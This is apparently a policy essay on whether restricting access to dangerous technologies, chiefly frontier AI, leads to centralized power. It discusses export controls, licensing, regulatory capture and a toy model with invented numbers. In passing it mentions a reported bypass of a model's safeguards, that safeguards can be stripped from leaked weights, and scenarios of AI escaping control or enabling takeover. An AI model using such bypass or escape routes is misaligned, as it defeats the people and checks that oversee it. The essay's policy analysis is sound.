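# Do Safety Strategies That Restrict Access Lead to Centralized Power?

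## The claim and how to test it

One way to make a dangerous technology safer is to keep most people from getting it. Governments do this with export bans, licences and secrecy rules, and companies do it by offering a product only to customers they have vetted. Critics, many of whom now write about artificial intelligence, argue that these restrictions escalate. People find ways around the limits, the authorities widen them in response, and eventually a licensing system or a monopoly lets a small group decide who gets the technology. The main counterargument is that people often get around controls, and governments often tolerate this without adding more. The question is whether safety strategies that restrict access lead to centralized power or tend to stop short of it.

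On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### What a containment-based strategy is

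A containment-based strategy tries to make a technology safer mainly by restricting who can obtain or use it. In the AI debate, this is usually called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses the term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

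Some people use "containment" much more broadly. Suleyman (2023), in *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, defines it as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". That definition includes car safety standards and a good deal of other ordinary regulation. A claim about containment in this sense would be too broad to test.

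Two other broad routes to safety are making the technology itself safe, so that it does less harm whoever has it, and resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows where each route acts. It divides harm from AI into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and wider effects follow from that. Its running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The developer could build a model that refuses such requests, or offer the model only through an online service and ban customers who abuse it. The targeted company could teach its staff to spot the emails, let very few people see sensitive files, and plant false documents to mislead anyone who gets in.

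Bernardi and colleagues group the developer's two options together, because both change what AI is available, and call the company's measures adaptation. A question about power requires separating the developer's options. A model that refuses to write fraudulent emails refuses everyone, but a service that screens its customers gives whoever does the screening power over the others.

In practice, a developer who relies on a model's built-in refusals is often relying on restricted access as well. Safeguards inside an AI model often last only as long as outsiders cannot get its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, a small team that has the weights can remove many safeguards cheaply. Howard (2023) goes further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model against misuse, so promising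 safe models amounts to promising that the public will never have direct access to one.

The line between resilience and restriction is also unclear. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan count the screening of synthetic DNA orders and the tracking of dangerous materials as resilience. Screening does restrict access, but to DNA rather than to AI. Restrictions on access to AI also vary. The forum post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* distinguishes limits on using a model through its developer's interface, on who may deploy it commercially, and on releasing its weights. A company can close an interface after opening it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any test of whether a restriction escalated therefore has to specify first what it restricted.

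### Circumvention, chokepoints and licences

Circumvention is any way of obtaining the restricted thing despite the restriction, such as smuggling, copying, independent invention or bypassing a safeguard. It need not be illegal. Howard's list of ways to get hold of a restricted AI model includes blackmail and bribery, but also training one, which cost about $100 million in 2023.

A chokepoint is a scarce input or passage through which most access must go, which makes it possible to control that access. Nuclear weapons have one, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and both are hard to make. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) draws on a related idea, the "chokepoint effect," which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman define as the ability of privileged states to control other parties' access to crucial points in economic or information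 networks. Chokepoints worry critics even when they work well, because whoever uses one to keep out terrorists can also use it to reward friends.

A licensing regime requires people to get an authority's permission before they carry out an activity, whereas liability lets them act first and holds them responsible for any harm they cause. Licensing does not have to concentrate power much if many people can get a license, as drivers can in most countries. The AI proposals that alarm critics would license far fewer. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argues against a version in which only certain approved companies and organizations could build state-of-the-art models.

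De facto licensing is an arrangement that is voluntary in law but requires official approval in practice. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that called for a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Adam Conner nevertheless called the result de facto licensing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, describes it in much the same way. A fair way to settle such disputes is to treat the arrangement as voluntary if a company can decline without being worse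 off.

Monopoly control means that one state, body or company, or a closed group of them, alone may hold the technology or decide who does. This is wider than the economist's monopoly, which has a single seller. The definition includes closed groups because some of the most drastic scenarios involve one. For example, the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments nationalize the first labs to build superintelligent AI and then jointly keep everyone else from acquiring dangerous systems.

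Power centralization is a fall in the number of independent actors who hold a technology or who decide who may use it. These two numbers can change independently. With driving licences, for example, millions of people can drive, but a handful of offices decide who may. A technology can also lose holders without any official action, because it has become too expensive for most of them. Howard, who opposes licensing, thinks the market already strongly favours the big AI companies because of advantages such as Google's store of data and its in-house chips. If the AI market narrows after a restriction, the restriction may therefore have had little to do with it.

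### Whose power

Critics who agree that power would become concentrated disagree about who would gain it. Conner worries about the state, specifically a president who could secretly decide which models are released and who sees them first. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, likewise describes power moving from technology companies to the government. ("Frontier" AI means the most advanced systems at a given time.) Power could also gather in a group of states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses schemes that rely on a "club" of technologically advanced states and so risk deepening the divide between members and everyone else. Critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime.

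Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that the world is "drifting" toward a handful of firms deciding who can work at the frontier. Howard thinks the groups with full access to the best models could become more powerful than any state, but also that a board with the power to license those models could become the most powerful group in the world.

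Other writers expect the state and the companies to share control. Under the June order, developers and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. The Just Security essay argues that this lets the leading firms and the White House control advanced AI jointly and shut out competitors. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns of the same combination of "a few companies and U.S. agencies". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the big companies had read the government's unpublished review rules, while open-source developers largely had not.

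The same evidence can support one of these fears and ease another. Suppose a government takes over a decision that four companies used to make separately, each about its own product. The number of deciders has fallen from four to one, so power has centralized by the definition above. Someone who feared the companies might still call this progress, so it matters who gained power as well as how many deciders remain.

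### How strong the claim is

The claim has weaker and stronger versions, and people switch between them. The weakest is that restriction sometimes escalates, which one clear example is enough to prove. A stronger version is that restriction usually escalates. Testing that requires a fair sample of restrictions, including the uneventful ones that get little attention.

The strongest version of the claim is structural drift, meaning that the strategy itself produces escalation toward centralized power, rather than a war, a scandal or a particular government causing it. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this claim when they write that if governments try to keep advanced AI capabilities out of reach, their interventions "will necessarily get more demanding". A series of escalations would not prove structural drift, because a government that tightens its controls in wartime might have done so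 even if nobody had smuggled anything. The pressure to escalate could also exist while courts, costs or lobbying usually prevent escalation. The critics would then be right about the mechanism but wrong about the usual result.

Strictly speaking, critics predict that demands for control will grow. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if advocates of restriction cannot name the point at which they would stop, one should expect demands for unilateral government power to "keep escalating". But governments reject many demands. For weeks before the June order, people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American drugs. In the view of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), the order ruled this out. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's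 *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (2026). The signed version made testing voluntary and reduced it to at most 30 days. In the same month, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explored how nonproliferation could extend from AI chips to models, algorithms and data. One of its illustrations is a possible international agreement that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. The paper is good evidence that people are asking for more control, but it doesn't show that anyone has granted it.

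Demands are also easy to make. Someone has called for a monopoly on almost every dangerous technology, so if every such call counted as evidence, the claim could not fail. A demand deserves more weight when people who run the restriction or can change it make that demand in response to a leak.

Those people can respond to circumvention by tightening the restriction, tolerating the leak, or abandoning the restriction. Some advocates of control deliberately choose toleration. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for AI nonproliferation while acknowledging that complete assurance may be unattainable. It relies on several imperfect layers of defence and presents nonproliferation as a temporary way to give policymakers time to build resilience. An example of abandonment is the US restrictions on exporting encryption software, which court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back.

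Structural drift occurs only if tightening is the normal response and reduces the number of holders or deciders. Tightening does not always reduce that number. For example, adding customs officers at the same border tightens a control without changing the list of permitted owners.

### Six questions, six cases

Arguments from history tend to go badly when each side brings its favourite analogy. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, describe the standard remedy in political science, which is to ask the same general questions of every case. One aim of the method was to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy when something new came along. For restrictions on technology, the questions are these:

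1. What did the authorities restrict, and at which chokepoint?
2. How did people circumvent the restriction?
3. What did officials, experts or companies then demand?
4. What did they adopt?
5. Did fewer actors end up in control?
6. Was circumvention the cause?

The sixth is the hardest, but timing helps. If a control began as a monopoly, it did not escalate into one, and a demand made before the first leak cannot have been a response to it. The reasons officials gave at the time also help, though officials who want more power for other reasons may use smuggling as a pretext.

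George and Bennett also require that all the cases belong to one class of events, which here is attempts to limit a technology's dangers by restricting who may have or use it. The six cases include radio and telephone licensing, nuclear weapons and encryption because people in the debate cite them. They also include chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens because control over these looks stable, so they have a fair chance of disproving the claim. Export controls on AI chips and the treatment of frontier AI models in 2026 are current cases, and most of today's argument is about them.

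These six cases were chosen for convenience and are not representative. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. Precedents that people still cite decades later are likely to be the dramatic ones. Picking chemical weapons because they look stable also selects by outcome, in the opposite direction. The six cases are not independent either. People who design AI controls often have the nuclear regime in mind, and the two AI cases, both unfinished, involve the same government in the same few years.

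Six cases chosen this way can show that escalation sometimes happens, and tracing the sequence of events in each can show whether circumvention drove it. But they cannot show how often restrictions escalate. If four of the six did, that would not mean two-thirds of all restrictions do.

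## Why evasion might push control into fewer hands, and why it might not

The argument that restrictions drift toward centralized power has five steps:

1. Some people will get around any limit on access.
2. Each leak makes the existing limit less useful.
3. The natural repair is a wider limit.
4. A wide limit needs an authority with discretion over everyone.
5. Governments rarely give such authority back.

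Howard made the AI version of this argument in 2023, as did Kapoor and Narayanan, who made it again in 2026. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained more precisely why a limit on AI would become less effective over time. Economists and lawyers had worked out the later steps long before, in arguments about milk prices, trucking licences and marijuana. The conclusion depends on all five steps, so somebody who gives each one an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance.

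### Leaks and falling costs

Howard thinks leaks are unavoidable because a trained model is just a long list of numbers, which can be copied for free once someone has stolen it. Any company on the Fortune list he cites of the world's largest could also easily afford the $100 million or so that training its own model would cost, since even the smallest took in $7 billion a year. He also doubts that limits on computing power would work, since gamers around the world could link their graphics chips over the internet and train a model together.

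This shows that some people will evade a limit, but not that the people authorities worry about will. Even a limit that is often evaded could stop most dangerous people. A company with $7 billion in revenue would risk a lot by running an illegal training project. A terrorist cell would risk less, but it is unlikely to have $100 million. Howard himself says a mass training effort by gamers would be difficult to organize. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang point out that AI chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects. Officials can count them, and satellites can spot a large undeclared data centre.

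Leaks are harder to dismiss when the restricted capability keeps getting cheaper to match. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to deny people a set level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. One with a frontier target concerns only the most advanced systems of the moment. The distinction matters because building the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular model gets cheaper.

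Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost $33 million after one year, $3.7 million after three, and about $410,000 after five. By then, a government that began by monitoring a handful of companies would have to monitor everyone with enough money to buy a house.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training by a factor of three each year. Several newer estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from better training data and other software improvements, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for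 AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median estimate of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it warns that the method is unreliable. After five years, the $100 million model would cost $1,000 at tenfold a year, or about $3.1 million at twofold.

The $1,000 figure is hard to take literally. Researchers know how much computing power went into only a few models, and nobody has tracked one capability getting cheaper at that pace for long enough. The cost of running a model, which is all a thief or downloader has to pay, does fall more slowly over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average, but that the rate dropped from 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.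 Even the slower rate would make a fixed-capability target unworkable within a few years.

A better objection is that small groups may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing power. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. According to Epoch AI, the paper's experiments found that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a very small training run, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A group with little hardware would see less improvement than the headline rates suggest. But Epoch AI thinks much of the remaining progress came from better data, and some of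 those improvements help small developers most. For example, a developer can train a small model on a bigger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early model built this way, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the computing power.

A frontier target doesn't wear out in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so the largest training runs remain conspicuous. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She says her argument doesn't apply to frontier targets, or to the danger that AI systems might escape human control.

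This narrows the drift argument a good deal, but the argument still applies to the cases that frighten people most. Someone who wants to engineer smallpox can use any model good enough for the task, even if better ones exist.

### From a leak to a wider limit

Toner illustrates the next step with a thought experiment in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the level of enrichment required, keep falling. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective as the number of people and materials to watch grew rapidly. Toner thinks AI, unlike nuclear technology, is developing this way, because a task that once required a world-class computing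 cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

People who design AI controls expect the same pressure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. It concludes that the amount of monitored hardware "needs to expand (or begin large)". This is better evidence than a critic's prediction because the paper is about how to make such monitoring work.

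Kapoor and Narayanan drew the same conclusion from older numbers in their 2023 essay on licensing. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the best open language models in 2023, took two months to train on fewer than 400 chips, at a cost they estimated at under $1 million. They expected that governments would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" to keep up, and that licensing would gain them a few years at most.

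The general form of this argument is much older than AI. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises gave the classic version in his 1950 lecture *Middle-of-the-Road Policy Leads to Socialism*, and *How Price Control Leads to Socialism* (1966) reprints the central passage. In his example, a government wants poor families to have more milk, so it caps the price. The farmers with the highest costs lose money and switch to butter, cheese or meat, which leaves less milk. To keep these farmers in business, the government caps the prices of what they need to produce milk. Their suppliers then cut back, so the government has to cap the prices of what those suppliers buy. In the end it sets every price and wage in the economy.

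Mises's farmers aren't breaking the law, but like smugglers evading an export ban, they move to wherever the rule doesn't reach, and the government extends its controls to follow them. Mises says in the same passage that the government can instead repeal the cap and stop trying to control the price of milk. He leaves less room for this in *The Significance of the Theory of Price Control*, where he writes that government "cannot be satisfied with a single intervention". That is too strong, because plenty of countries have controlled rents or food prices for decades without nationalizing everything else. They put up with shortages and black markets, a possibility that Mises's example leaves out.

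In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh describes how a government might tighten a failing rule instead of dropping it, even if no one wants more power. He calls this the enforcement need slippery slope and uses marijuana as his example. Some people would rather keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned, they would rather see the ban enforced harshly than ignored.

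Suppose, for example, that 30% of voters hold the view just described. Another 40% want a lightly enforced ban but prefer no ban to a harsh one. The remaining 30% want a harsh ban, with a light one as their second choice. In a vote between legality and a light ban, the ban wins 70 to 30. People then flout it, and in a vote between light and harsh enforcement, harsh wins 60 to 40. The result is a harsh ban, even though 70% of voters would prefer legal marijuana to a harsh ban.

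If AI models required a licence that nobody checked, the same process could plausibly lead to a much stricter licence. But the voters in the drug example would also repeal the harsh ban by 70 to 30 if they could vote on it, so the ban would last only if something prevented that vote.

Politicians also sometimes narrow a proposed limit. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their 2026 essay, covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, even though bomb recipes did leak.

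Kapoor and Narayanan nonetheless think AI is on a slippery slope. They ask supporters of strong restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. The answer depends on why the first limit exists. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on slippery slopes, notes that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification. If an AI licence is justified on the grounds that nobody should have a certain capability, the same grounds will justify a wider licence each time the capability gets cheaper. A licence meant only to inform governments about the largest training runs gives them no reason to inspect personal laptops.

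### Who would run the wider limit

A rule can cover everyone without giving anyone much power. Speed limits cover every driver, but the police who enforce them can't decide who is allowed a fast car. The drift argument holds only if the rules are broad and officials can also choose to approve one applicant and refuse another.

AI makes official discretion hard to avoid, because the same model can help a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist. Officials have to judge users and purposes, or decide which models may exist at all, instead of just listing forbidden objects. Kapoor and Narayanan think that truly enforcing nonproliferation would mean restricting both open-weight models and online access to capable ones, which would require licensing regimes with ongoing authority over releases.

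They call such measures "extraordinary", and consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm (such as a company whose product somebody else misuses), or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. By this standard, they rate export controls on chips as modest and voluntary testing before release, which was still a rumour when they wrote, as relatively mild.

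Howard expects something far more drastic. He quotes Yo Shavit, who wrote an influential proposal for monitoring AI chips and conceded that complete enforcement at the level of the chip would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit called highly unacceptable. Howard replies that nothing less would work, because people can train large models by connecting personal computers. But such surveillance would be necessary only if the authorities insisted on catching everybody. Shavit, for example, wants controls but rejects enforcement that goes this far.

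If an authority does get discretion, the industry it regulates may influence how it is used. The Chicago economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He argued that established firms would rather control who can enter their business than receive a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the cash. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

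People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for an AI licensing regime as an example of regulatory capture.

Regulation can benefit an industry even when no one is acting cynically. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why some American towns closed their bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the law because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported it because it shut down their competition. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added that the regulators were content too, because the law was easy to administer. In AI, the people who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and the companies that could most easily get a licence would be the bootleggers, who might gain even if the fears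 were entirely justified.

Stigler's rule has too many exceptions to support the drift argument on its own. In an otherwise admiring piece, ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a weaker version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. A rule may do more good than harm overall and still favour big firms, because they can better afford to comply. Peltzman's examples are the requirement that drug makers prove their products safe and effective, and the banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller American banks closed. This weaker version may be more worrying for AI, because it requires only a large fixed cost of compliance and applies even when officials are honest and have no discretion.

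Two details in Stigler's own article count against drift. Political influence depends on more than size, so small firms can gain from regulation too. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler also thought some industries, such as domestic service, would not seek control over entry because nobody could enforce it. If AI models became as easy to produce as Howard expects, a licence would keep out fewer rivals, so the big companies would gain less from it.

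### Why the power might stay

Howard warns that turning back would be very hard and perhaps impossible. He borrows a comparison with leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades after its dangers were known because some companies made so much money from it. Under a licensing regime, some people would similarly come to depend on the licence for their income.

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave a more general account of why governments keep new powers, which he called a ratchet. The US government grew rapidly during wars and depressions, then shrank when the emergency ended, but not to its earlier size. Agencies and legal precedents remained, and the public had got used to the government's larger role. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the growth of government describes the same pattern, including the reversal of much of the wartime expansion.

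The ratchet is good evidence that a crisis can leave lasting powers behind, but weaker evidence for structural drift. Higgs's episodes begin with a world war or a depression, outside causes that structural drift has to exclude, and each includes a large retreat. He also measured how much of economic life the government directs, not how many people may hold a technology.

Volokh describes two other ways in which a first step can make a second one easier, neither of which requires a crisis. One is practical. In his example, gun registration might make confiscation easier because the government would already know who has the guns. A register of AI chips could do the same for a later rule about what their owners may train. The other is a change in attitudes. A total ban on handguns looks extreme where there are no gun laws, but after a ban on small, cheap handguns, it may look like a moderate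 choice between the existing law and a ban on all firearms.

The best objection comes from the later history of Stigler's examples. By 1983, Yandle listed airlines and trucking among the successful reforms, along with telephones and banking. He noted that some airline executives wanted their regulated prices back. New technology had made some protected businesses obsolete. In other cases, fuel prices rose, or customers moved and the old routes no longer suited them.

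Yandle expected full deregulation to be rare, because a regulation is usually the result of a costly political fight and the winners will defend it. But in his examples, changes in technology and costs helped persuade governments and firms to give limits up. That fits poorly with the drift argument, in which cheaper technology leads governments to widen their limits on AI.

### People who accept central control openly

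Some writers agree that effective restrictions would require a powerful authority, and think the danger could justify one. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually reach a level at which civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself.

He illustrates this with "easy nukes", a scenario in which physicists discover that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a passage in which governments might try to ban nuclear physics research or get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electricity. Nuclear civil wars might end only when nobody could build another bomb.

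This is very close to Toner's uranium story, but Toner and Bostrom draw different lessons from it. Toner concludes that indefinite nonproliferation is the wrong goal, and that the time a restriction gains should be used to build defences. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilize such a world would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". By preventive policing he means surveillance and interception good enough to make it virtually impossible for even a small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.

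The disagreement is mostly about how bad one leak would be and whether society could adapt. A control that stopped 95% of attackers would be a failure if a single person could destroy a city and nobody could defend it, but a great success if most attacks were survivable and defences improved. Bostrom's argument is about what a vulnerable world would need, so someone could accept all of it while doubting that AI will create such a world.

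Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a more practical version, in which governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Chips could report their location and shut down key functions if moved to a forbidden country. Governments would also protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and companies would add safeguards against misuse.

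They justify the focus on chips by pointing to a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation is a strong reason to target frontier models, but a much weaker one for their stated aim of keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists, because the computing power needed to reach any given score keeps falling. Toner reads them as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely, but elsewhere their paper treats prevention as a way to buy time. On that reading, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Toner says that many other advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, also want a delay of a year or two.

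The Multipolar Strategy's licensing plan would give officials a lot of information and some discretion. Firms with a strong record of compliance could earn exemptions, which sounds reasonable but is easier for an established firm than for a new one. The strategy also calls for tight control over who gets chips. Yet it is meant to preserve several independent powers and keep any single state from monopolizing the most powerful AI. It assumes that rival powers would sabotage any project that tries for dominance.

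### Why control might stop part-way

According to the drift argument, a leaky control will soon either fail or expand. But it could also stay in place and leak for decades without anyone doing much about it.

A leaky control can still be worth having because it delays evaders. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a control that multiplies an evader's cost by m delays them by log m ÷ log r years. A tenfold increase in cost delays them by about two years if costs fall threefold a year, one year if they fall tenfold, and seven months if they fall fiftyfold. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan think chip controls cause a delay of a few months at most, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones, but they still think reasonable people can disagree about those controls.

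A control also deters people it could not physically stop. Many companies could afford to train a banned model, but a moderate chance of punishment may be enough to deter them because they have shareholders, offices and bank accounts that a court can reach. The same threat does little against a foreign government, so deterrence works best on those who were least likely to cause a catastrophe.

Enforcement also gets more expensive as it covers more computers. Checking the twenty largest buyers of chips is cheap, and most of them will cooperate. Checking every small data centre is much more expensive, and checking every gaming computer would cost an enormous amount and make people hate the government. Yandle observed that regulators try to minimize their own burdens, including the cost of enforcement and the anger of legislators, which gives them a reason not to check gaming computers.

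Courts can also strike down a rule, firms that lose sales can lobby against it, and one agency can defend its territory against another. Yandle describes the amount of regulation as an equilibrium between opposing forces, which lasts until an outside shock disturbs it. He wrote that the saloon "is still with us", even though bootleggers and Baptists may have campaigned together for a century.

However, resistance can backfire. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that veto points accumulated over decades have made ordinary American policymaking so slow that unilateral executive action often looks like the only way to get anything done. If a legislature blocks every moderate control, a president might have to choose between doing nothing and declaring an emergency.

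### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when evasion should lead to more control and when it should lead to less.

Suppose N actors are capable of doing harm with some technology. A share s of them have to go through the chokepoint, where the authority can reach them, and the rest have a way around it. The authority chooses how strict to be, from c = 0 (no control) to c = 1 (complete control at the chokepoint). Each actor does an expected harm h if nothing stops them, so the total harm is

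N·h·(1 − s·c)

Control costs k·c²/2, where a larger k means that control is more expensive. Squaring c makes the early measures cheap and the later ones expensive. The authority wants the sum of harm and cost to be as low as possible, so it should tighten control until the next bit of tightening costs as much as the harm it prevents. An extra unit of strictness costs k·c and prevents N·h·s of harm. The best choice is therefore

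c = N·h·s ÷ k

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. With h/k = 0.01, three situations look like this:

| Situation | N | s | Actors within reach (N·s) | Best c | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.45 | about 30h |
| More capable actors, most of them within reach | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.80 | 36h |
| More capable actors, most of them out of reach | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.30 | 91h |

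More actors evade the chokepoint in both of the later situations than at the start, yet the authority should nearly double its control in one and cut it by a third in the other. The right level of control depends on how many actors the chokepoint still reaches. Control can stop more actors if the technology spreads mainly to people who still buy their chips from the same few suppliers, but when it spreads mainly to people who can download it, strict control has large drawbacks and stops few of them.

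A critic would point to the 91h in the last row. Control has become looser, but the harm has tripled, and an authority in that position is unlikely to accept s = 0.3 as fixed. It could ask for new powers that bring people back within reach, such as monitoring home computers or banning open-weight models. In the model, raising s from 0.3 back to 0.8 reduces the combined harm and cost from 95.5h to 68h, so the authority would gain from any new power that cost it less than 27.5h. This illustrates the drift claim. Loosening looks sensible in the model only because s is held fixed.

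It also assumes that the authority counts all the losses that control causes. Much of the loss falls on other people, in privacy, business or research that never happens. An authority that counted only half of the losses would choose c = 0.60 in the last situation instead of 0.30. But a high c is not the same as centralized power, since even a lax rule could leave every decision to one official.

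### Power without restriction

Power can also concentrate when nobody restricts access. The discussion so far has compared restrictions only with a world in which access stays open and power stays spread out.

Howard acknowledges that people with full access to the best models can use them to improve the data, the training methods and eventually the next models, so the leaders may extend their lead. He expects this feedback loop to make big companies bigger even without a licensing law, and he objects to licensing because he thinks it would make the problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise noted in 2023 that a few technology companies stood to profit most from AI even as models spread widely.

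The scale of training has a similar effect. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, fewer and fewer organizations will be able to pay for one. Publishing every algorithm would not fully solve this, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the biggest algorithmic improvements helped most at the largest scales of computing power. Open access would give millions of people older capabilities, while only a handful of organizations would have the newest ones.

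Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. If they are right, waiting for the technology to spread would be a poor defence, since the leader might need only a short time to secure lasting power.

Howard could reply that licences and secrecy rules would make such a lead more likely, because they hold back everyone except the leader. Many restrictions do this, but not all. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to deny each other technology through sabotage, which would target whoever is about to get too far ahead.

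## Radio and telephone licensing

The United States began requiring a federal license to transmit by radio in 1912, when almost no one had a radio. Regular broadcasting began only in 1920. Control of the American telephone system was stricter, because one company decided what its customers could attach to their lines. The authorities defended both controls as protection against a physical harm, and people got around both.

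### Interference

In radio, the harm is interference. A receiver picks up everything on the frequency it is tuned to, so two nearby stations that share a frequency can make each other unintelligible. Faint, distant stations also cause interference, because every broadcaster sends a steady carrier wave along with its programme. Two carriers at slightly different frequencies produce a tone in the receiver, and the tone's frequency equals the difference between them. Stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) would produce a whistle about two octaves above middle C. In the 1920s, such whistles ruined reception in much of the American countryside.

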